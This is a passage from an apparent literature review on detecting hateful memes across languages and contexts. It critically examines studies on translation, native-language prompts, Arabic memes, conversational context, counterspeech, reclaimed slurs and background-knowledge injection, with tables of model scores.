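One Arabic meme shows how translation can make a joke look hateful. It is a familiar joke about couples, in which one partner complains and the other reacts with exaggerated innocence. The complaint translates literally as "You made me hate girls," but the verb is weaker in colloquial Arabic than "hate" is in English, and the sentence means something like "you've put me off dating." The literal translation loses that tone and puts the word "hate" next to a protected group, and the model flagged the meme as hate speech.

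Wang and colleagues blame safety training in English, which they say teaches models to react to that pattern of words, but they did not test this explanation. An English speaker who saw the quarrelling couple would probably also understand "you made me hate girls" as an exaggeration, so the model seems to have ignored the picture as well.

Translation can also hide an attack. According to Wang and colleagues, translating captions into English often removes the signs of sarcasm in Bengali, and it turns pointed political references in Arabic dialect into neutral phrases. Human ratings of translation quality may not reveal the problem. Native speakers gave the Arabic-to-English captions an average of 3.75 out of 4 for preserving meaning, despite the changes to political references.

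Unlike a real translation system, the experiment used Google Translate on only the caption and left any words inside the picture in the original language. A model judging a "translated" Arabic meme might see an English caption beside a picture full of Arabic. Translating everything could lower the scores further, because the original wording would be gone, or raise them, because the caption and picture would be in the same language. The study also did not test giving the model both the original caption and a translation, which a platform could easily provide.

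### Native prompts and examples

Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts in the meme's own language and "one-shot" learning "significantly enhance detection". In their one-shot condition, the prompt included one labelled meme for each possible answer. Native speakers chose these memes as typical of the culture. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the six languages.

| Model | English prompt | Native prompt | English prompt with examples | Native prompt with examples |
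|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |

All six models did better with a native-language prompt and examples than with a plain prompt in English. Five gained between 2 and 5 points. InstructBLIP gained 28, but it had started below chance, so the examples may have taught it the task and little about culture.

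Native prompts alone lowered the average of four of the six models. The largest drop among the better models was GPT-4o-mini's, from 0.621 to 0.553, and most of it came from Arabic. With an Arabic prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 57% of the harmless Arabic memes, compared with 22% with an English prompt. Wang and colleagues think it overreacted to individual Arabic words. The exact size of the drop is doubtful. The paper lists a score of 0.316 on the Arabic memes with the Arabic prompt, but its error rates imply about 0.46 if 13% of those memes were hateful, as in the full dataset. With 0.46, GPT-4o-mini's average would still fall, to about 0.58.

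Gemini 2.5 Flash's small gain from native prompts is even less reliable. The German error rates are consistent with a test set of only 19 memes, 8 harmless and 11 hateful. In a set that size, the native prompt corrected just one verdict, which raised the German score from 0.635 to 0.708. Without that correction, Gemini's six-language average would have fallen slightly. Bui and colleagues also note that the dataset's makers translated the German captions from the English Hateful Memes dataset, so the memes are not native German examples.

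The evidence for adding examples to an English prompt is stronger. Adding them raised GPT-4o-mini's average by 3.6 points and Llama's by 7.8, although the 19 German memes account for much of Llama's gain. It made almost no difference to Gemini or Qwen, and CogVLM2 got worse. The researchers used one fixed set of examples per language, so the results don't show whether other examples would have worked as well. They report no significance tests for these averages.

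So "significantly enhance" is too strong for native prompts, as Bui and colleagues' results with GPT-4o also suggest. Examples seem worth trying with models that do badly without them. None of the six models is current, and newer ones may respond differently.

The six languages also leave out most of the world. Wang and colleagues mention Africa and Southeast Asia as gaps, and none of the studies in this section tests a language of sub-Saharan Africa. Apart from English, Arabic is the only language in these studies that is widely spoken in Africa.

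### Arabic memes and the line between mockery and hate

In *AHA-Memes*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test of a single language. They gathered Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X, and used a small model to select a pool with more hateful content than usual. Three trained native speakers then labelled 5,000 memes from this pool, 1,850 of them as hateful. An insult counted as hateful only if it attacked people for a protected characteristic.

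The table shows results on the 1,000 test memes. The share of harmless memes flagged is calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The last column is d′, which here measures the ability to tell hateful memes from harmless ones.

| System | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes found | Harmless memes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.711 | 46% | 6% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.628 | 28% | 3% | 1.37 |
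| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.499 | 10% | under 1% | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.643 | 32% | 4% | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with five examples | 0.708 | 45% | 7% | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 66% | 13% | 1.52 |
| MARBERTv2, fine-tuned, reads only the words | 0.709 | 60% | 18% | 1.15 |

The general models missed most of the hateful Arabic memes and rarely flagged harmless ones. GPT-5-mini, however, often flagged the harmless English memes in FBHM. A platform that adjusted its prompt to reduce false alarms in English could easily miss even more hateful memes in Arabic.

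GPT-5 has a much lower macro-F1 than the fine-tuned Qwen model, but their d′ values are fairly close. Under the bell-curve assumption behind d′, GPT-5 would have found roughly 60% of the hateful memes instead of 28% if it had flagged 13% of the harmless ones, as the fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuning on 3,500 Arabic memes improved Qwen's ability to tell hateful memes from harmless ones, but much of the gain in its macro-F1 came from flagging more memes.

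Gemini 2.5 Pro may have flagged so little because it treated sectarian, religious or misogynistic attacks as humour or satire. Kmainasi and colleagues read its explanations and found that it did so despite recognising the pictures and understanding the dialect. In *Harm or Humor*, Gemini 3 Pro excused harmful jokes in much the same way. In these cases the models understood the references but separated jokes from attacks differently than the annotators did.

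The models' detailed labels fit this account. GPT-5 labelled 878 of the 1,000 memes "humor", whereas the annotators labelled 332 that way. However, some of the extra labels may be reasonable, because the annotators could use "humor" only for harmless memes, and a hateful meme can also be an attempt at humour.

The AHA-Memes annotators' agreement on whether a meme was hateful was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Annotators within each Multi3Hate country reached 0.39 to 0.47 on a similar scale. The two sets of memes differ, but the AHA-Memes annotators also had several rounds of training and a detailed guide with examples. A guide like this gets people to apply the same rule, but their agreement doesn't show that everyone in the Arab world would choose it.

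The guide also differed between languages. The English version lists caste as a protected characteristic, while the Arabic version lists sect and social class instead. The guide gives a joke about peasants as an example of hate, and readers of the Arabic version have clearer grounds for calling such a joke hateful.

Kmainasi and colleagues also had the commercial models write out their reasoning in English or Arabic before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.709 with English reasoning and 0.726 with Arabic, while GPT-5 scored 0.642 with English and 0.647 with Arabic. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly worse in Arabic. This is further evidence that the language of the prompt or the reasoning matters less than Wang and colleagues suggest.

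Examples helped the untrained Qwen model if there were enough of them and they resembled the meme being classified. Five similar memes raised its score from 0.643 to 0.708, but five random ones raised it only to 0.648. A single similar meme lowered it to 0.574. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because their prompts included an example of each label and a single meme can show only one.

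Trained systems have since done better on part of the same collection. *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams trained systems on 4,500 of the memes and classified the other 500. The winner combined 22 models, most of them versions of Qwen3-VL, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.823. A system that used only the text scored 0.770, so the text contains much of the information needed to classify the memes, as it did for MARBERTv2.

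The remaining mistakes were mostly confusions between hateful mockery and harmless sarcasm or humour. According to Alam and colleagues, telling them apart depends on who the target is. More Arabic training data had not removed this difficulty, which also appears in the English-language tests of sarcasm.

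## Missing context about the speaker and the conversation

A post often shows who a joke is about, but not who is telling it, who it is for, or what it responds to. The earlier meme of the Ruritanian clock tower, captioned "Setting my watch by our new neighbours", changes meaning with this context. If a resident posts it under a news story about immigration, it mocks Ruritanians as unreliable. If a Ruritanian posts it under her cousin's apology for missing lunch, it is a family joke. If a tenant posts it and adds that her landlord sent it when she asked about a flat, she is reporting prejudice. A model that receives only the meme has no basis for judging these three posts differently.

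The platform knows who posted the meme and what came before it, and can choose whether to include that information in the prompt.

Most of the research on this problem covers text posts and models that read only text.

### How the thread changes people's judgments

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers judge whether 8,018 English tweets were abusive, first with the earlier tweets in the thread and, about three months later, without them. Three workers judged each tweet in each round, and the majority labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without the thread but only 800 (10%) with it.

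In one thread, a user plans to phone somebody who ignored an email and demand to know why, with a lot of swearing. Another user replies, with an expletive, that he is hanging up. The reply sounds aggressive by itself, but in the thread he is pretending to be the person who gets the call. Swearing also explains much of the overall change in labels. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it.

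The drop from 18% to 10% may overstate how often context shows that a post isn't abusive. The researchers could use only tweets still online in 2019, which included about 39% of those labelled abusive in the original dataset and 55% of the others. The missing tweets probably include much of the worst abuse, which would be abusive in any thread.

Context can also make a post look worse. The reply "Exactly" is harmless after a remark about the weather, but not after a call to expel immigrants. Menini and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pavlopoulos and others in which context made Wikipedia comments seem more toxic, although the study compared only 250 comments. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, asked people to label Reddit comments as hate speech, counterspeech or neutral. For most comments, the judgment changed when people saw the preceding comment.

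### Conversation as input to a classifier

Menini and colleagues also trained classifiers on both sets of labels. The best, based on BERT, reached a macro-F1 of 0.893 on isolated tweets but only 0.756 to 0.766 on tweets with their threads. Brook and Markov take this as evidence that carelessly adding a lot of context can do more harm than good.

The experiment doesn't show this, because the labels changed along with the input. The classifier that read isolated tweets had to match labels from people who hadn't seen the thread, while the one that read threads had to match labels from people who had. The second task is harder because swearing is a much less reliable clue. Even a program that reproduced every isolated-tweet label would score at most 0.83 against the labels made with context. The researchers don't report testing a classifier without the thread on the labels made with context,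 which they would need to do to find out whether the thread helped. They did rule out the smaller number of abusive tweets as the main cause of the gap, since a large gap remained when they gave both datasets the same number.

In other studies, conversational context usually helped a little. Brook and Markov cite one in which user names and article titles added 5 F1 points, and another in which earlier Facebook replies added 6 points to a classifier that identified the targets of hate. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) studied Spanish replies to news posts about COVID-19. Brook and Markov report that headlines and earlier comments added 2 points when the task was only to detect hate, and 6 when it was to sort the hate into types. Yu and colleagues also report significantly better results when the preceding comment was included.

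The gain from adding context can be close to zero. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained models on English and Danish comments. Their best model had an average F1 of 82% with context and 81.6% without. This average also covers constructive tone and agreement with the parent comment, so the effect on hate speech detection alone could be larger or smaller.

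These studies test whether conversation helps a classifier match a given set of labels, which probably explains most of the apparent conflict with Menini and colleagues. The type of context may also matter, since a headline states the topic in a few words, whereas the Twitter threads had gaps where users had deleted messages. Giving the classifiers more than one earlier tweet made no significant difference.

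### Memes with the posts around them

In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested eight multimodal models on 2,455 memes from X, Weibo and 4chan's politics board, with and without the text of the post that contained each meme. The table shows four of the models. The share of harmless memes that each model flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall.

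| Model | Hateful memes found: meme alone → with post | Harmless memes flagged: meme alone → with post | Accuracy: meme alone → with post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% → 89% | 6% → 20% | 86.3% → 85.5% |
| Gemini-3 | 42% → 60% | 4% → 11% | 67.0% → 73.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83% → 87% | 9% → 15% | 86.8% → 86.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58% → 63% | 1% → 6% | 76.7% → 77.1% |

When given the post text, all four models flagged more memes, both hateful and harmless. Gemini-3 became more accurate because it had been flagging too few, but none of the models got better at telling hateful memes from harmless ones. GPT-4o's d′, a measure of this ability, fell from 2.4 to 2.1, and Gemini-3's fell from 1.6 to 1.5. The older LLaVA-v1.6-13B reacted differently, finding 98% of the hateful memes without the post text but only 45% with it.

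Xing and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine a meme with its post. This may be true, but their dataset is a weak test of it. GPT-4o was right about 86% of the memes without seeing the posts, so most of them seem not to need that context. The average is a poor measure of performance on the memes that matter here, such as one in the paper that looks normal alone but mocks people's health when combined with its post. The labels are also imperfect. Three small models proposed them before people checked them, and one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then achieved the highest accuracy in the test.

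*MemeReaCon* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models understand the connection between a meme and its post, with no questions about hate. For 1,565 memes from Reddit, the models had to decide whether the post explained the meme or the meme illustrated the post. With only these two options, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 83% of the time and GPT-4o 72%.

No published multimodal test seems to change only who posts a meme while keeping the meme and its thread the same, so the evidence about speakers comes from studies of text.

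### Counterspeech and quoted hate

People who argue against hate speech often repeat it. For example, someone who writes that the charge of Jewish greed goes back to medieval stereotypes has to mention the charge to reject it. Philosophers call this mentioning words, as opposed to using them.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether systems recognize this difference, using hateful statements and replies written by experts. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the replies as hateful and missed 20% of the hateful statements. Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, labelled 21.1% of the replies as identity attacks and missed a third of the hateful statements. The small multimodal models tested on FBHM also flagged counterspeech in memes.

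GPT-4's false-positive rate for counterspeech was 12.2% when the reply defended Jews, 9.1% for people of colour and 4.8% for Muslims, but 2.2% or less for LGBT+ people, women, migrants and disabled people. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that models react simply to the mention of certain groups. However, the rates may also differ because replies defending some groups repeat harsher claims. Changing only the group's name in each reply would separate these explanations.

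Most of the false positives disappeared when the prompt included an explanation of the difference between use and mention, examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of counterspeech that GPT-4 flagged fell to 1.6%, while the share of hate it detected fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The replies themselves apparently contained most of the information GPT-4 needed, so these errors were largely misreadings. The revised prompt would help less with a reply that makes sense only alongside its parent post. It could also let through attacks disguised as criticism of hate, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

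### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against them by using it among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends largely on who is speaking, which the post may not reveal. Older classifiers tend to treat posts with reclaimed slurs as abuse. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, two text classifiers rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic.

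For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing a slur against Black people, gay men or women. Members of the affected communities said whether they would want a model to report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would if the author did not. The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled study of extremist forums.

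The researchers compared the share of annotators who would report a post with Perspective's score for it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.42 when the author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 otherwise. Perspective has no information about the author, but its scores fit the assumption that the author isn't Black, so they are likely to penalise Black users who use the word among themselves. Assumed authorship made little difference to the gap for the other two slurs.

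Community members often disagreed about whether a use of a slur was reclaimed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance, their agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the one against gay men and −0.03 for the one against Black people.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems, none of them current, on the same posts. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than a program that always answers "reclaimed", and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard, which was built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

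The systems agreed least with the labels for posts containing the slur against Black people. The annotators agreed no better than chance about these posts, so the majority label is partly arbitrary and no model could match it reliably. Chance and Chang see the systems' low agreement as a sign that they understand Black users' language least, but the gaps in Perspective's scores are better evidence of unequal treatment because they don't depend on a single correct label.

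The prompt with definitions also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had done. The original prompt didn't mention the author. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model improved by between 0.11 and 0.27 in F1 for reclaimed uses, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. Some of the improvement may come from the information about the author rather than from the definitions, since the comparison doesn't separate the two. This is still the closest any of these studies comes to testing the value of information about the speaker.

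### Harmless posts in a benchmark of moderators

A benchmark can hide over-flagging if its own labels mark harmless content as unsafe. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) combined ten text datasets into one collection of about 263,000 items, each labelled safe or unsafe. The paper's own model, SafePhi, reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the test portion, ahead of OpenAI's moderation model (0.77), Llama Guard (0.74) and ShieldGemma (0.61).

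SafePhi had been trained on the rest of the same collection, so it had learned how posts in these datasets were labeled. Its lead mostly disappeared on other data. On a separate set of hateful tweets, it scored 0.53, while Llama Guard scored 0.66 and OpenAI's model scored 0.65.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In the slur portion of the collection, 98% of the comments are labeled unsafe, including non-derogatory uses and words that only look like slurs. Elsewhere, the benchmark labels "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" and a sentence about a Muslim burial at sea as unsafe. The burial sentence may have been hateful in its original thread, but nothing in the sentence itself is hateful. A moderator loses points for allowing such posts.

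Machlovi and colleagues report no false-positive rates for counterspeech, reclaimed slurs or neutral mentions of groups, so their results can't show which moderator over-flags these posts least.

### The cost of knowing who is speaking

The thread is the easier kind of context to justify using, because its messages are already visible to the people in the conversation and a human moderator would normally want to read them. But a platform would still have to process other people's words to judge one user's post.

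Account data is more sensitive. To recognise a reclaimed slur, a model might have to guess a user's race or sexual orientation from a biography and old posts. A wrong guess could lead to an unfair removal, and even a correct one creates a record of something the user may have chosen not to disclose. Users who say little about themselves would get less benefit of the doubt, and a bigot could claim to belong to the group. A user's history could also lead the model to flag a post that breaks no rule.

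It isn't clear that such guesses help much. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system for Italian and Spanish tweets that estimated, from each tweet and its author's biography, how likely the author was to be LGBTQ+. The system then used what it had learned to detect reclaimed slurs, but did no better than a classifier without this step. That is only one result with small models, and richer account data might help more. But even knowing a user's identity for certain wouldn't settle every case, since members of a group can insult each other and often disagree about what counts as reclaimed.

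Chance and Chang suggest that platforms automate only decisions that don't depend on the speaker's identity, and send the rest to human reviewers. The reviewers would also need to see the thread, or they would lack the same context as the model. Platforms could also let users explain themselves on appeal. Users could then choose what to reveal, but only after the platform had acted.

Many decisions may not require knowing the speaker's identity. In the study by Chance and colleagues, annotators who considered a post derogatory tended to make the same decision about reporting it whether or not they imagined the author as a member of the group. The sample was too small for statistical significance, but the pattern suggests that a platform could ask about identity only when a post is not clearly derogatory.

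## Supplying background knowledge at the time of judgment

A platform may not know who is posting a meme, but much of the other context the meme depends on is public. For example, a moderation system could look up the fact that the clock in the Ruritanian capital runs late before judging the joke about punctuality. Researchers use the term knowledge injection for giving a model background facts it may lack, from a database, an encyclopedia or another model.

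A typical system works in four stages. It picks out what needs explaining, such as a name in the caption or a building in the picture. It fetches an explanation from a reference source or has a language model write one. It then combines the explanation with the post, and a classifier or multimodal model judges the result. A system that doesn't detect a clock tower in the picture won't look it up, and one that finds an article about the wrong tower adds a false fact. Even the right article may contain so much architectural history that the model misses the joke in the post.

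### Where the background comes from

One common method, entity linking, finds names in a text and matches each one with an encyclopedia article. Brook and Markov tested a linker called REL, adding the first two sentences of each matching Wikipedia article to the post. REL has trouble with names in lower case, which are common online. For example, when a tweet said that "trump" had sought visas for foreign workers, REL added that a trump is a playing card that outranks the others, and that the United States is a country in North America.

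REL found at least one name in 45% of the tweets in Latent Hatred and in the captions of 31% of the memes in MAMI. In a sample of 100 tweets, 18 of its 79 links were wrong, and it missed another 28 names. Memes are harder because the relevant name may belong to someone shown in the picture. When Brook and Markov ran REL on written descriptions of the pictures, it found thousands more names, but the most frequent were SpongeBob SquarePants, Thanos and Gordon Ramsay, who appear in popular meme templates. An article about SpongeBob would rarely help anyone judge the meme.

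A second source is ConceptNet, the database of everyday associations. Adding it made GPT-4o-mini more cautious about sarcasm but no better at recognising it. ConceptNet covers ordinary words, so it can supply information for most posts, but it seldom contains the particular fact a joke depends on.

Lists of hate terms, such as Hatebase, are more specific, but they explain words, and a meme may refer to an event, a face or a film scene. In *Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (2022), Cao, Lee and colleagues wrote that they knew of no database that could supply the cultural background of hateful memes. They relied instead on what a language model had learned in training.

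The newest approach has a large model write the background for each post. The model takes the whole post as input, so it can identify which "trump" the tweet means. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from 2024, generated background text saying that Donald Trump's businesses had hired foreign workers through a temporary visa programme, and that critics contrasted this with his rhetoric on immigration. However, nobody checks the text, which can contain false claims written as fluently as true ones.

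### Background for tweets and misogynous memes

Brook and Markov compared three sources of background knowledge (Wikipedia summaries, ConceptNet and text generated by Gemini) on the Latent Hatred and MAMI datasets. They trained a small neural network on 80% of each dataset to make the final judgment and tested it on the rest. The network's only input was a list of 768 numbers, which a program called SBERT computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. For a meme, that text consisted of the words in the picture, transcribed by Gemini, and Gemini's one-sentence description of the image.

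The researchers also tried four ways of combining the background from Gemini with the post. The table shows the macro-F1, averaged over ten runs, for classifying tweets as hateful or not and memes as misogynous or not.

| Background | How it joins the post | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Wikipedia summaries | Added to the text, one vector for both | 0.70 | 0.78 |
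| ConceptNet | Separate vectors, side by side | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Written by Gemini | Added to the text, one vector for both | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Written by Gemini | Separate vectors, side by side | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Written by Gemini | Mixed with the post inside SBERT | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Written by Gemini | Gemini rewrites the post to include it | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| None, Gemini gives the verdict itself | – | 0.70 | 0.86 |

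Separate vectors worked best on both datasets, probably because the background is much longer than the post. The average tweet has 17 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Gemini's average explanation has 78. When they share one vector, the tweet makes up less than a fifth of the text, so the vector mostly describes the explanation. With separate vectors, the network can learn how much weight to give each. Rewriting the post, or mixing it with the background inside SBERT, makes the two harder to tell apart. On tweets, both methods did worse than using no background.

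The comparison is slightly unfair to the older sources, because Brook and Markov tried each with only one method. With the same method, Gemini's background beat the Wikipedia summaries by 3 points on tweets and 6 on memes. It beat ConceptNet, a list of everyday associations, by only 1 point on tweets and 5 on memes. The Wikipedia result also contradicts an earlier study by Jessica Lin, which reported a 10-point gain from such summaries.

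Gemini's larger lead on memes may come partly from visual details, not just knowledge. Gemini had the picture when it wrote the background, while the network otherwise had only a one-sentence description, so the background could supply details that the description left out.

The prompt also asked Gemini to point out any implicit meaning or sarcasm, so its text often went beyond facts. In one meme, a woman leans over a car engine, and in the caption she wonders what she is looking at, because it isn't the kitchen. Gemini wrote in its background text that the joke is based on a sexist stereotype, which almost gives away the answer. Brook and Markov had tried to prevent such hints by not telling Gemini that they would use its text to detect hate speech.

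### Asking the stronger model directly

A model that can write this explanation can presumably also judge the meme. When Brook and Markov asked Gemini directly whether each meme was misogynous, it scored 0.86, slightly more than the best system that used the background Gemini wrote. Asking directly was also faster, because it takes one request per meme instead of three for the caption, the description and the background.

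On tweets, Gemini's own verdicts scored 0.70, lower than the network's score without any background knowledge. But the network had learned from about 17,000 labelled tweets what the annotators considered hateful. Gemini had seen none of them, and its prompt didn't define hate speech.

When classifying six types of implicit hate, Gemini had an F1 of 0.08 for incitement, compared with 0.53 for the network without background knowledge. Latent Hatred defines incitement unusually broadly, but Gemini's prompt listed only the names of the types, so a model could know the relevant background on white nationalism and still fail this test. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Brook and Markov mention a tweet about Israeli Jews moving to Berlin that the dataset labels as a hateful stereotype, although it is apparently a link to a news report.

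Neither result shows that Gemini lacked facts that the other sources could have supplied. To test this, the researchers would have had to give Gemini the Wikipedia summaries, or a better source, and then ask for its verdict again.

### How added background causes errors

Gemini's background corrected more of the network's verdicts than it made wrong, but it still caused many new errors. With the background in a separate vector, the network missed 68 misogynous memes that it had caught without the background, and flagged 63 harmless memes that it had let through. These 131 errors are 6% of the 2,199 test memes. Because MAMI is evenly split, the rise in macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 means about 130 more correct verdicts overall, so the background must have corrected about 260.

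The tradeoff was worse for tweets, where the network gained 3 points but made 158 new misses and 187 new false alarms, 8% of the test set. Some of these verdicts might have changed anyway, since two networks trained the same way can disagree about a post if they start from different random settings.

In one case, Gemini supplied the wrong background for a meme. The meme shows Bill Cosby, an American comedian whom many women have accused of drugging and sexually assaulting them. It makes light of the accusations by suggesting that somebody will stop laughing after a drink. Gemini misidentified the people in the picture as a married couple from the sitcom *Family Matters* and described the meme as a humorous warning against overindulgence. The network then classified it as harmless.

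The network had judged this meme correctly without the background, but it can't have recognised Cosby then either, since the description mentioned only a man and a woman with mugs. Something in the wording probably led it to the right answer, and the false background then supplied an innocent interpretation.

Accurate background can also mislead. One tweet warned about what becoming a "groyper" does to your life. Gemini correctly explained that groypers are a far-right, white nationalist movement known for antisemitism, and that the tweet probably referred to the consequences of joining. The network flagged the tweet as hateful, apparently because it attributed the movement's views to an author who was warning against it.

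Counterspeech seems especially vulnerable to this error, because an accurate explanation of it will contain many words associated with hate. The network also flagged a feminist meme about the different things that empower different women, even though Gemini correctly explained that the meme supported women's choices. Brook and Markov suggest that words such as "feminism" and "empowerment" often appear sarcastically in MAMI, so the network may have learned to treat them as signs of misogyny.

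Background also caused the network to miss explicit hate. It missed a tweet that endorsed killing all Christians, although Gemini had noted, after neutral remarks about the history of Christianity, that many definitions of hate speech cover calls for violence against religious groups. Brook and Markov think long explanations make a short, hateful post look more like a description. A platform could avoid some of these misses by looking up background only when a post's meaning is unclear, although they did not test this.

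### Definitions of Chinese slang

Better evidence that facts can help comes from Chinese memes. In Chinese internet slang, "vegetable dog" means somebody who is bad at something, which a literal translation doesn't reveal. For *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a database of 2,870 such terms, with definitions that explain their origins and harmful connotations. For each meme, a small language model suggests search terms, the system retrieves matching entries, and another model filters out the irrelevant ones.

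The researchers then asked several models whether memes were harmful, with and without these definitions. Every prompt also included a harmful and a harmless interpretation of the meme. The table shows the results for models without fine-tuning. The share of harmless memes flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy: without → with definitions | Harmful memes found | Harmless memes flagged |
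|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.6% → 61.9% | 77% → 88% | 67% → 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.3% → 70.2% | 43% → 55% | 12% → 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.4% → 67.4% | 36% → 48% | 9% → 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.7% → 59.2% | 58% → 66% | 47% → 48% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 73.1% → 75.7% | 69% → 75% | 22% → 23% |

All five models found more of the harmful memes and raised hardly any more false alarms, so the definitions made them better at telling harmful memes from harmless ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.3.

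The gain may be smaller on new posts. Some entries in the database come from notes annotators made while working on the same collection of memes, so the database probably covers these memes unusually well. Qwen-VL-Max, the strongest of the five models, gained the least. Without definitions or the two interpretations, it was right 71.9% of the time, more often than any of the four small models were with both.

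Fine-tuning the four small models on labelled memes also removed most of the benefit of the definitions, which then added between 0.1 and 0.5 points for three of the models and 1.8 for LLaVA.

Supplying a definition doesn't help when the error has another cause. One meme lists the questions that "Asian parents" ask, such as whether you have done your homework and when you will be back. The system retrieved a correct description of the stereotype but still judged the meme harmless. It also judged a joke that adults toil like cattle and horses harmless, despite having a correct definition of the idiom. The annotators had labelled this joke harmful because it spreads negative values and a sense of helplessness, but plenty of people who understand the idiom would disagree.

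The system can also retrieve background on the wrong concept. For a meme that recommends strangling someone to stop his snoring, it looked up "snoring". It still judged the meme correctly because the violence was obvious.

### Small models with help and large models without

A platform that can afford a strong model needs to know whether background knowledge helps that model, or at least whether a small model with background knowledge can beat it. Most studies only compare small models with and without this knowledge.

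*They Said Memes Were Harmless* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) describes CROSS-ALIGN+, a system that detects objects, symbols and names in a meme and looks them up in ConceptNet, Hatebase and Wikidata (a database of facts about people, places and things). The system then feeds the results into the model's internal representation of the meme. The researchers also fine-tune the model to separate abusive memes from similar harmless ones, and the system fills in a template to explain each verdict.

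CROSS-ALIGN+ raised the average macro-F1 of eight models with about 7 billion parameters by 12 to 14 points on the five tasks in GOAT-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, went from 59.0 to 72.3. The original models had neither the background knowledge nor the fine-tuning, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the knowledge.

To measure that, the researchers removed one part of the system at a time. Removing the knowledge lowered the score by about 7 points on average, compared with 4.6 for the fine-tuning and 2.3 for the explanations. But the paper's figures are inconsistent. The complete Qwen system has a macro-F1 of 72.3 in the main results, 74.8 in this test and 63.5 in a second test that breaks the results down by task. The 74.8 is the system's accuracy in the main results, so it may have been copied from the wrong column. In the second test, removing the knowledge lowered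 Qwen's score by only 4.6 points. The knowledge probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

Tripathi and colleagues didn't test a large model. On Hateful Memes, their Qwen system reached 77.0% accuracy, about the same as GPT-4o without added knowledge in Van and Wu's study. On MAMI, it reached 83.4%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.86 in Brook and Markov's test. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different selections of memes, but they don't suggest that the added knowledge made a small model perform better than an older large one.

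One of the system's explanations shows a possible source of false alarms. The system flags a picture of Pepe the Frog with the words "Welcome to our neighborhood" because the cartoon frog has links to the alt-right. The database would supply the same fact for a harmless Pepe meme.

Tripathi and colleagues also replaced hate symbols with harmless icons that looked similar. Macro-F1 fell by less than 4%, which they treat as a sign of robustness. But if the symbol was what made a meme hateful, replacing it should change the verdict, so some of the unchanged verdicts may be mistakes.

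*Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (Tzelepi and Mezaris, 2025) supplies background that is closer to description than to outside knowledge. The researchers used MiniGPT-4, a small open model, to write ten descriptions of each meme and list ten emotions it might provoke. A typical description mentions a protester holding a sign with a political message. The researchers turned the picture, caption, descriptions and emotions into separate vectors, much as Brook and Markov did, and trained a small classifier on them.

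The table shows its accuracy with two different encoders, the programs that produce the vectors. LongCLIP can read much longer texts than CLIP.

| Test set | Encoder | Picture and caption only | With descriptions and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C, 354 memes about COVID-19 | CLIP | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| Harm-C | LongCLIP | 85.6% | 86.2% |
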